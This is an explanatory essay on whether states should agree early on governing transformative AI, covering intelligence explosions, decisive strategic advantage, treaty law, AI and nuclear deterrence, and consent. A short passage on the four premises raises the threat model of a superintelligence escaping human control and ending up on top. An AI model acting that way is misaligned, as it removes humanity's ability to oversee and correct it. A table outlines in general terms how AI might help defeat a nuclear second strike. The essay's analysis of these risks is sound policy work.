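# Early International Agreement on Transformative AI: Consent, Timing and Decisive Advantage

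## Transformative AI and the question of when to govern it

Early international agreement on transformative AI is the idea that states should settle how to govern this very powerful technology before any of them can impose its own terms on the rest. Supporters think AI could give one state or company a lead that nobody else can undo. If so, the resulting rules depend heavily on whether governments bargain before or after that lead appears. Critics doubt that such a lead will come, and many who expect one doubt that any treaty would survive it.

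### The basic terms

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, defined it by its effects and left open what kind of system would produce them. Because readers kept taking the term to mean something smaller, Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. On those charts, the change that followed the industrial revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death or either world war. AI would meet this definition if it did for mental work what steam power did for physical work, but not if it only made office work a tenth faster.

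Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do. An AGI could keep a company's accounts and then redesign its products. DeepMind's AlphaGo, by contrast, was a narrow AI, which played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at virtually all economically useful work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it may be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it is already here.

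An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research, so that capabilities rise far faster than before. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, describes it as a loop. AI systems join the research workforce, the enlarged workforce builds better AI systems, and those enlarge the workforce again. Part of the loop already exists. At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

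Whether the loop accelerates depends on the returns to research effort, written *r*, which measures whether each round of progress adds enough research labour to offset the growing difficulty of the next. Once AI does all the research, progress fades if *r* is below 1, holds steady at exactly 1, and accelerates above it. Central estimates from past data range from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, its pace would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. Many things could slow it, including a shortage of compute (the chips and computing time that experiments need) and the months that a large training run takes. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. They judge that AI's contribution has not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but is probably getting close.

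A decisive strategic advantage is a lead over all rivals that lets its holder secure the outcomes it wants "across all levers of power" and sustain that position indefinitely (Patell and Guest, *Demonstrating Restraint*, 2026). The American monopoly on nuclear weapons after 1945 met neither condition, since it did not give Washington control of Soviet policy and had ended by 1949. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a scenario that would meet both in its note *AGI and World Government* (2026). In this scenario, which the note calls speculative, the first project to reach superintelligence automates more than 99% of the economy, disarms every other military power without bloodshed, and stops anyone else from building a superintelligence.

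### Who builds frontier AI

In late 2026 three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable systems, and Chinese developers are some months behind. That makes the United States the leading state, even though its government does not build frontier AI itself. Patell and Guest think this matters less than it seems, because the government can buy what the companies make and may develop closer ties with them as the stakes rise. Rivals may also assume a connection that does not exist. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

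President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

Most other governments have no frontier developer in their country and so no direct control over the technology. A few have indirect leverage. Forethought points out that countries could threaten to withhold essential components for making advanced chips, and might gain access to the leading project's AI that way. The remaining governments can only gain influence through some kind of agreement.

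### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Political scientists call the arrangements by which states govern an issue a regime. *Structural causes and regime consequences* (Krasner, 1982) gives the standard definition, which covers the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which actors' expectations converge. In the regime for the ozone layer, for example, states first agreed on general aims in a 1985 convention, then took on specific obligations in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Scholars disagree about how much regimes matter. Krasner describes one camp that dismisses them as ineffectual at best, another that sees them as an inherent part of international life, and a third that thinks they matter only under certain conditions. The authority of a consent-based regime rests on the free agreement of those it binds. The alternative is an order that a dominant state uses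 its power to impose.

States usually give that agreement through treaties, and the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out how these work. Negotiators settle a text and representatives sign it. Signing a major treaty does not normally bind a state to it, but it shows that the state is willing to proceed and obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The state becomes bound when it ratifies. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* (1999) explains that the time between signing and ratifying lets a government win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. The treaty enters into force once the conditions in its text are met. Often a fixed number of states must ratify, and sometimes certain kinds of state must be among them; a treaty on AI might well require both the United States and China. Other states can join later by accession.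 A state that stays out owes nothing under the treaty, and a treaty that one state extracts from another by unlawful force, or the threat of it, is void.

The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 but has never ratified it. The convention's rules still carry weight there because they largely restate customary law, the long-standing practice that states accept as binding.

A state can leave a treaty on the terms the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties agree. If the treaty has no exit terms, a state usually cannot leave unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. In those cases, it must give at least twelve months' notice. At the tenfold pace described above, ten years of AI progress would occur during that period. A state may also argue that circumstances have fundamentally changed, but the grounds are narrow and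 the change must be one the parties did not foresee. Governments that signed a treaty because they feared an intelligence explosion would struggle to use this argument if one occurred.

No authority above states enforces any of this. Parties must perform a treaty in good faith, but if one commits a serious breach, the Convention's main remedy is to let the others suspend or end the treaty, which frees them from their own obligations. States also keep their word because they fear retaliation, sanctions or damage to their reputation. All of these deterrents depend on the injured parties still having something the offender needs.

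### Where the idea came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the question of timing in *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005). He used the word singleton for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which might be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. He thought a breakthrough in AI could give one agency a decisive lead, and that the agency could then stop others from catching up. It might also use its lead to harm everyone else or to seize enormous resources. He added in a parenthesis, which anticipates much of the later argument, that a singleton created before the breakthrough could have shared the benefits more fairly.

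Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined decisive strategic advantage, and writers on national security took up the idea a decade later. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes two of the best-known statements of it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a lead of only months could be decisive if an intelligence explosion were rapid. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote that a country that alone had superintelligence might overpower its rivals as thoroughly as the Spanish conquistadors overpowered the Aztecs.

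Detailed proposals for agreement followed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a pact to hold superintelligence back, with a staged path towards it. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a plan for an American-led project modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. It also proposes a convention that would begin when AI crossed defined thresholds. The United States would then pause frontier development for a month and call other nations together to draft treaties. Two months later, Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considered a bargain in which the United States and China agree to divide future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise dominate.

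### The case in four premises

These proposals differ a great deal in what they would have states sign. The case for signing early, however, comes down to four premises.

1. One actor may gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI.
2. Once it has that advantage, the consent of others no longer constrains it.
3. States can reach an agreement before then.
4. Such an agreement can last, even when one party becomes strong enough to break it.

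A critic needs to refute only one of them, and critics who reject different ones expect very different futures.

Many sceptics do not believe AI could give anyone a decisive lead. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to pass any breakthrough to other countries before its owner gains much from it. Patell and Guest also find it "not at all clear" that a decisive advantage is possible, since its holder would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation below a disastrous level. These sceptics can accept that AI may be as important as anyone says, but they expect the balance of power to survive and so see no need to hurry diplomacy.

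Almost by definition, the winner of a decisive advantage would no longer need others' consent, so the dispute is about what else might restrain it. Forethought allows that a winning project could choose to return power to others, for instance by publishing its models. Patell and Guest look for steps the United States could take in advance to make it difficult, or even impossible, for it to threaten another country's survival later. Someone persuaded by these ideas would expect restraint within the leading state to achieve much of what a treaty would. The premise that the winner would be a state may also be wrong. Rendall and colleagues warn that if superintelligence escapes human control, it might itself end up on top, which is a different reason to want an agreement.

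Those who think agreement beforehand is impossible tend to believe either that great powers give up freedom of action only after a catastrophe, or that a country in the lead has no reason to bargain. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew directly out of world wars, which gives the first belief some support. Some conclude that the practical course is to make sure the right side wins, which is the main argument of Aschenbrenner's chapter "The Free World Must Prevail". Even *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that its proposed pact will not take effect immediately and would give up the American technological lead.

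Some people who would like an agreement doubt that it can last. Forethought observes that once a party is confident it could take most of the resources by defecting, it has a strong selfish reason to do so, and damage to its reputation will not stop it. Patell and Guest add that intentions can change, because leaders are replaced and because power may change them. Anyone who finds these arguments conclusive will look for safeguards that do not depend on promises. Two such safeguards are a deliberate balance of capabilities and an arrangement in which each side keeps the means to disable the other's AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the second Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

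Together, the four premises describe an opportunity for agreement that may not last, but accepting them does not commit anyone to signing. They do not show that a bargain made in ignorance is better than one made later with more knowledge, and a citizen of the leading state could accept all four and still prefer that their own country win.

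## Could a lead in AI become decisive, and would anyone notice in time?

The best AI model does not by itself give a state power over others. The state would have to apply its lead in AI research to industry and then to weapons before that lead could become decisive, and rivals could catch up or hit back at any stage.

### From faster research to military power

If AI takes over AI research and the returns are high enough, the leading developer speeds up before its rivals do. The same lead in months then becomes a much larger lead in capability. At today's pace, a developer seven months ahead has seven months of progress that its rival lacks. If it works ten times faster during those seven months, its lead is worth almost six years of progress at today's pace. The rival may later speed up in the same way, but the leader can use its advantage in the meantime.

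Industry would come next, as AI designs products, factories and the robots that work in them. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, who think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling AI without agreeing to slow down. In the 2023 expert survey, more than half the participants gave at least a 50% chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI overtaking people at most tasks. The leading state could then use this capacity for new weapons, cyberattacks and influence operations. Cyberattacks would probably come first, since they need no new factories.

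In Forethought's note on world government, MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe where this sequence could end. Whoever builds the first AGI must decide whose instructions it follows. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board, which would then control that AGI and every system it built. If superintelligence followed quickly, the board could decide what happened to everyone else, which would make it a world government in practice even if nobody had intended to create one.

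The argument assumes that developers can make an AGI do what they want, and its force depends on three features of the intelligence explosion:

- **Speed:** how fast capabilities rise.
- **Scale:** how long the rapid progress lasts, and so how capable the resulting systems become.
- **Concentration:** how far the project can manage without outsiders.

MacAskill and Hadshar say that nobody knows how an explosion would score on these three measures, but that present evidence cannot rule out high scores on all of them. They think a private company is the least likely to gain a decisive lead, because its government could watch it and take it over. Concentration looks doubtful at present, since a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan. But a project that already had enough chips might not need new ones during the critical months.

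### How large the leads are now

The most cited figure for the American lead is seven months, the average since 2023 in Epoch AI's data, which run to December 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single score and compares when American and Chinese models reach the same level. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) assumes that the seven-month gap will continue. The scores are imprecise, however, and the margins of error for Google's Gemini 3 Pro (154) and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (145) overlap.

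Newer figures cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the best of these are Chinese. Epoch AI estimated that they lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from a different set of benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can prepare for public tests, so the smaller figures may understate the gap. All these comparisons leave out models that the leading companies have built but not released.

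The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

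Compute matters because a rival that obtains a leaked model does not also get the data centres needed to run it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that current cybersecurity cannot stop a state from stealing a model, and that very advanced AI may not be decisive against a rival whose AI is only slightly worse. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, agrees that other states will not be far behind. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he expects them to be limited mainly by the computing power they have for adapting and running AI. A state with a fourteenth of the leader's chips could run only a fourteenth as many copies of a stolen model.

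China may have the advantage in industry. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate and leads in energy infrastructure. The analyst Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through manufacturing and services, and are not aiming at AGI. If power depends on industrial capacity, an American lead in models might matter less than it seems.

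### How fast AI is speeding up its own development

The best outside evidence comes from METR, an independent evaluator to which Anthropic gave internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (November 2026) estimated that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. At double the old pace, a seven-month lead equals fourteen months of progress at the old rate, which is a real change but still far short of the six years in the example above.

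Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect much more. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) sharply shortened their forecasts. All the update's forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. The forecast extends that trend, so it does not independently confirm the speed-up. The trend would have to steepen considerably to produce a lead of years.

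### What it would take to disarm a nuclear power

Even a lead of years might not be decisive against a state with nuclear weapons. Most of those who doubt that AI could be decisive base their case on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. James Fearon points to North Korea, which has 7% of America's population, a minuscule economy and thousands fewer warheads. Yet the United States can neither safely invade it nor make it stop developing nuclear weapons. He concludes that vast economic growth from AI would not let the leading state conquer a nuclear-armed rival or coerce it on vital matters.

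In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described three ways to defeat a second strike. The attacker could destroy the whole arsenal, disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down the missiles that survive. They doubt that AI will make any of these reliable. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks a state with a large lead in AI could defeat a second strike by the mid-2030s. The table lists the technical conditions for doing this. The middle column gives mostly Pimpale's methods, and the right-hand column gives mostly the countermeasures that Lalwani and Winter-Levy describe.

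| What the attacker must do | How AI might help | What the defender could do |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent a launch before the first warheads land | Find software flaws that confuse or delay warning systems; build fast missiles that cover 2,000 km in ten minutes | Keep several separate networks, deep bunkers and standing orders for submarine commanders |
| Find and destroy every submarine at sea | Combine radar satellites that spot wakes, lasers that see up to 200 metres down, and underwater drones | Jam the sensors; play recorded submarine noise from decoys |
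| Find and destroy every mobile launcher | Sift satellite images to shrink the search area | Cover roads with netting, build dummy launchers, drive faster |
| Destroy every missile silo | Guide missiles to within metres of the target | Build more silos; raise the alert level |
| Stop whatever survives | Cut the cost of tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit | Add decoys and missiles that manoeuvre; deliver bombs by undersea drone or smuggle them in |

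The attacker has to do nearly all of this within minutes. A single submarine that escapes could ruin the attacker, since it can carry as many as 200 warheads. Pimpale adds that leaders must also overcome their reluctance to use nuclear weapons at all. The article suggests that very accurate, low-yield warheads could cut expected deaths from tens of millions to tens of thousands, which might weaken that reluctance.

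Nobody could rehearse such an attack against the real target. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent adviser could estimate the odds of an operation with thousands of uncertain steps. Small failure rates also compound, so a plan with a thousand independent steps that each work 99.9% of the time would succeed only 37% of the time.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the attacker's choice in a formula. A first strike is worth attempting only if the prize is worth more than

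V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π

π is the probability that the strike disarms the victim, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is the cost of attacking. Ignoring I, an attacker who is 50% sure of success needs a prize worth at least as much as the damage from full retaliation. An attacker who is 95% sure needs one worth at least a nineteenth of that damage, which is still a lot if retaliation would destroy the attacker's own cities.

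For the race to AGI, however, the paper assumes that the first state with an obedient AGI will dominate its rivals in every domain, which removes the threat of retaliation. Its conclusion that deterrence fails follows from that assumption. Patell and Guest leave open whether the first state would dominate, but they cite an unpublished manuscript in which Coates finds a decisive advantage unlikely on technical grounds.

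Pimpale argues for the opposite view on the basis of cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, attacking is cheaper than defending. AI could take over most of the design work and paperwork, and Pimpale expects this to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold. The evidence includes the accounts of two rocket companies, where research takes 28–48% of spending and administration another 21–22%. Eliminating both would cut costs only by a factor of two or three, so the rest of the saving would have to come from production, materials and parts. Even a tenfold cut would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile. Pimpale's example of a $100,000 interceptor would require a hundredfold cut, and the other side could still add cheap decoys.

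Physical bottlenecks can also work against the defender. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that work on America's first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. If AI greatly accelerated science, a rival might find a way to detect such submarines before their owner could redesign them. But the attacker would also have to build and launch its satellites and interceptors, while the defender could put up netting and decoys quickly and without advanced AI. Lalwani accepts that a very fast take-off in AI capabilities could change this assessment. For a time between the 1960s and the 1980s, the American navy tracked Soviet submarines fairly well, though never well enough for a disarming strike.

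The dispute is partly about how to reason about minds far better than ours. Fearon argues that no policy makes sense if we may imagine any power the laws of physics permit, so it is better to ask what a superintelligence could not do, such as predict the result of a coin toss that a general makes in private. He concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but considers near-universal mind control fanciful. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They compare people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

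On present evidence, a lead of a few months would not let anyone disarm Russia or China. The danger becomes serious if AI research speeds up far more than METR has measured and industry then keeps pace with it. But most countries have no nuclear weapons, and Fearon's argument applies to them only if a nuclear power is willing to defend them. A lead could therefore become decisive over them much earlier.

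### Why the threshold may be visible only afterwards

In 1949, American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet bomb test, and within weeks Washington knew that its nuclear monopoly was over. Progress in AI leaves no such trace, because it sits in datasets, private code and computing clusters that outsiders cannot easily assess. METR had to go inside Anthropic to measure the speed-up there, and the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also concluded that Anthropic's own risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

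Even people inside AI companies may not know when they have passed an important threshold. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress set in its own safety policy. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Waiting for clearer evidence would also be risky in a real intelligence explosion, because at ten times the present pace, a quarterly report would cover what now takes two and a half years.

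A military advantage is harder still to recognise, because it depends on what the rival has hidden and how it would respond. The only full test of a disarming strike is to carry it out, so a state might have the capability without knowing it, or wrongly believe it does. Intelligence agencies could easily miss the change too. In AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Eric Drexler, a writer on AI strategy, gives the example of Volt Typhoon, Chinese hackers who had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before anyone discovered them in 2023.

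Governments will therefore have to act on beliefs, and a false belief can do much of the same damage as a true one. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders think AGI can do, regardless of what it can actually do. A government that feared for its deterrent might build more weapons, prepare to launch them on warning alone or, in the worst case, attack first. Even if Fearon is right about submarines and missile defence, a government that disagreed with him could still start a war. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* applies the same idea to nuclear forces, where beliefs about technological progress affect how much risk countries will accept in adopting AI.

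### Is the uncertainty itself the danger?

In her chapter, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that AGI's arrival is less dangerous than the long period before it, when states cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. She starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions look to another like preparations for attack. Each side assumes the worst and arms itself, and may come to think that striking soon is safer than facing a stronger enemy later. Her historical example is 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow's deep uncertainty about each other contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

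She concludes that moving to AGI quickly could be safer than moving slowly, provided the main governments can watch the progress. They would need to see test results and the scale of training runs, but not the models' inner workings. She thinks that once AGI existed, it could help rivals simulate crises and foresee how the other side would read a blockade or sanctions. Since most crises escalate through misreading, even partly shared forecasts could help.

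Brundage, by contrast, argues that a faster race means more accidents and less time to correct misunderstandings. All three leading American developers have policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors do so. Outside testers now typically get days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for months.

Kreps's argument supports openness better than it supports racing. Openness would reduce the ambiguity at any speed of development, whereas a fast, secret race would leave rivals as ignorant of each other's progress as before, with less time to learn about it. She acknowledges that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it reveals its progress while its rival conceals its own. She also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If the AI Futures Project is right, the ambiguous period will be short whether or not anyone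 tries to shorten it.

Drexler's objection is more basic. He thinks uncertainty can also restrain states. No government can now be confident of winning an AI race, which gives all of them some reason to cooperate. If the winner became clear, the loser might see a threat to its existence and take extreme measures, possibly including nuclear ones. Kreps's remedy would therefore work best while the rivals were close. If one were already pulling far ahead, greater openness would show the other how little time it had left to act.

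## Whose consent, and to what?

A lead in AI would probably become decisive over weak states first, so the countries most at risk are the least able to insist on joining the negotiations. Supporters of early agreement often appeal to consent, but they mean different things by it, and a treaty may have one kind of consent and entirely lack another.

### Governments, peoples and individuals

Suppose the United States and China ratify a treaty that lets a jointly supervised project build superintelligence. Both governments have consented, but the American people have consented only in the sense that they elected the politicians who approved the treaty, perhaps in a campaign about other issues. The Chinese people had no such choice. The project might also kill a farmer in Kenya if it goes wrong, but neither she nor her government has consented to it.

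The law of treaties deals only with the consent of governments. Nothing in the United Nations' Vienna Convention requires the population to approve.

Consent can also be actual, informed or hypothetical. People give actual consent by doing something, such as voting or signing. It is informed if they understand what may follow, which is the standard doctors must meet before they operate. Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if they were reasonable and in a position to judge. The philosopher John Rawls relied on an idea of this kind. He held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, as Rost (2026) summarises it in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. Hypothetical consent can cover eight billion people at once, and even people not yet born, but it is also the easiest kind to abuse, since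 any government can announce what reasonable people would want.

Informed consent to superintelligence may be impossible at present. A patient can ask how often an operation fails, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely superintelligence is to go wrong, and AI companies keep much of the relevant evidence private.

People can consent to a procedure without consenting to each outcome. Voters on the losing side of an election reject the winner's policies but usually accept the winner's right to govern. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that important decisions must be open to challenge through recognised procedures that let the people affected supply information only they have, contest the result and demand reasons. An AI that could foresee every reaction to its deployment would still lack legitimacy if it imposed the best outcome without such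 procedures.

### The case against building it without asking

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, including two of the passenger's closest relatives. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, deciding whether to release a new model. The model might do far more good than saving five minutes. But nobody knows the odds of disaster, everyone's life is at stake, and Altman, unlike the driver, does not ask for consent first.

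The comparison depends on the size of the risk. Häggström would not object to a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a fatal crash, which is far safer than crossing a street. He puts the present risk from AI at well over 10%. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths. He thinks that figure deserves very serious weight but would not call such a risk morally prohibited on that basis alone, because philosophers dispute whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

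He wants democratic consent from the population as a whole, given in elections where AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. This is a more modest demand than the taxi example suggests, since Altman would not have to obtain eight billion signatures. He thinks such consent is necessary even if nothing goes wrong, because success would also upend work and most of social life.

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the choice to build systems more powerful than controllable tools belongs to "humanity as a whole". He calls it "deeply wrong" that the discussion sidelines nearly everyone, and urges the groups it leaves out to demand a place. In the closing chapter, *The choice before us*, he says he would accept further development if there were strong safety guarantees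 and "a meaningful global dialogue" had taken place.

Aguirre does not explain how humanity as a whole would get from dialogue to a decision. His plan for stopping needs far fewer people. The United States and China would each decide not to build superintelligence, an international agreement would follow, and a handful of companies in the chip supply chain would help to enforce it. In effect, he asks for the whole world's agreement before anyone builds superintelligence, but not before governments ban it. Treating the two differently is defensible if later generations can lift the ban, since they could not reverse an extinction.

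The best-known demand of this kind is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to stay in place until two conditions are met:

1. "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
2. "strong public buy-in"

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed the Statement soon after its launch. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, as a signatory. Later counts differ. The Statement's website has shown 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition, while Rost gives over 133,000. Even the larger number is fewer than two in every 100,000 people alive, so the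 signatures show that the demand has support but cannot be taken as the world's refusal.

Under the Statement's second condition, the prohibition would remain if the public did not want superintelligence, even if every scientist agreed that it was safe. The Statement calls this condition "buy-in", while Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed it, describes it as "widespread public consent" in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. The Statement does not specify which public must agree, by what majority, or who would certify the result. One government could hold a referendum and another could commission an opinion poll, and both could claim to honour the Statement.

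### Vetoes, the cost of delay and ordinary government

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström discusses, argues that requiring consent from everyone at risk would give each person a veto, which would in effect prohibit every project that affects many people. He sees no way around this, because under any weaker requirement individuals cannot opt out, so it is not informed consent. Häggström accepts the point, gives up the medical model and turns to elections instead. Hansson's dilemma defeats a demand for unanimity, but it does little to excuse a company that has asked nobody.

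Refusing to build AI is also a gamble. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in return for continuing AI development. His own is 2%. He reasons that AI might save us from the many other things that threaten to wipe us out. Someone with a disease that advanced AI could cure might add that she never consented to a ban. Häggström replies that the risks accumulate. If each new model carries a 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases is just under a half. Whatever number Aaronson picks, the risk would fall on people whose Faust parameter is zero. Somebody has to decide whose tolerance counts, which again raises the question of consent.

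Governments often impose risks without unanimous consent. They license nuclear power stations, set speed limits and start wars. In July 1945, the American government tested the first atomic bomb without asking the rest of the world. Its physicists had concluded that the explosion was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, though they wrote in their report that further work on the question was "highly desirable".

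Governments can usually justify imposing such risks because citizens have procedures for challenging them. Citizens who dislike a power station can vote against the government, sue it or claim compensation. All of these remedies work less well for a superintelligence project. A Kenyan cannot vote an American president out of office, and nobody can vote or sue after human extinction. The comparison with ordinary government therefore supports building superintelligence without unanimous consent only if the people at risk have some way to object and be heard.

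Those who want the United States to win worry that Beijing might take the lead without asking anyone while Washington sought the world's permission. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described the race as one between a democracy and an autocracy, and wants to arm democracies with AI. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* answers that companies cannot promise a democratic future while they refuse the public a say now, and calls the present course "a form of tyranny". It notes that Altman said in 2016 that OpenAI was planning a way for people across much of the world to elect representatives to a new governing board, which OpenAI never did. That broken promise counts against trusting companies to organise consent themselves, but it does not answer the worry about Beijing. That worry is a reason to seek an agreement that covers both countries, so that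 neither falls behind by seeking consent.

### Why a kind ruler is still a problem

Some political philosophers would object to the winner even if it cured diseases, shared its wealth and invaded nobody. Philip Pettit gives the best-known account of why. He defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere with you arbitrarily, whether or not they use it. A slave with a gentle master may live comfortably for years, but he still depends on his master's mood and must take care not to offend him.

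By this standard, a decisive strategic advantage is domination almost by definition. The holder's good intentions affect how people live under it but give those people no control. Pettit holds that a state avoids dominating its citizens only if they have "equally shared control" over those in power.

Rost applies this test to a superintelligent AI with a limited role in government. A central bank has great power and expertise, but legislators can judge whether it meets its inflation target and can change its mandate. Human institutions could not oversee an AI in this way if it understood far more than they did. The usual remedy for domination is to reform the institution, but here the domination comes from the gap in ability.

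A human-run project with a decisive advantage would be a little easier to correct. Outsiders could at least understand its leaders' reasons, and the leaders could narrow the gap by sharing chips or giving others a veto, but only if they chose to. Rost's account of the Roman dictatorship shows why others couldn't count on that. In 458 BC the Senate gave Cincinnatus full powers to deal with a military crisis. He resolved it in sixteen days and resigned at once, although the law allowed him six months. This worked because a dictator's advantage was limited and Rome could punish one who stayed on. The holder of a decisive advantage would have neither of these reasons to give it up.

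Small countries are already at the mercy of large ones to a degree, but today they can often turn to a rival power for protection. If one power gained a decisive advantage, no rival would be able to protect them.

Pettit's view also implies that a country can consent to a treaty and still be dominated under it. A person who freely agrees to become a slave is still a slave, and a country that freely signed a treaty handing all power to one project would be in a similar position. To avoid this, the treaty would have to leave its members some lasting means of contesting what the project does.

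### A coalition of democracies or the whole world?

In Forethought's note on world government, MacAskill and Hadshar consider who should govern the first AGI project if it may end up ruling the world. They weakly prefer a coalition of democracies to a global democracy, but only in that scenario.

Their least controversial reason for preferring a coalition of democracies is that the United States would have to give up a lot of power in a global democracy. If other countries insisted on one, the United States might proceed alone, and the result could be close to autocracy. They also think that widening the coalition would gain little for the long-term future, because most of the beings whose interests matter are not yet born, or are animals or digital minds, and neither arrangement would represent them. They want many people in charge because a greater variety of moral views makes it more likely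 that some decision-makers will be thoughtful. But going from a coalition of democracies to the whole world multiplies the number of people represented by only about ten, compared with a hundred million when one ruler is replaced by a hundred million represented people.

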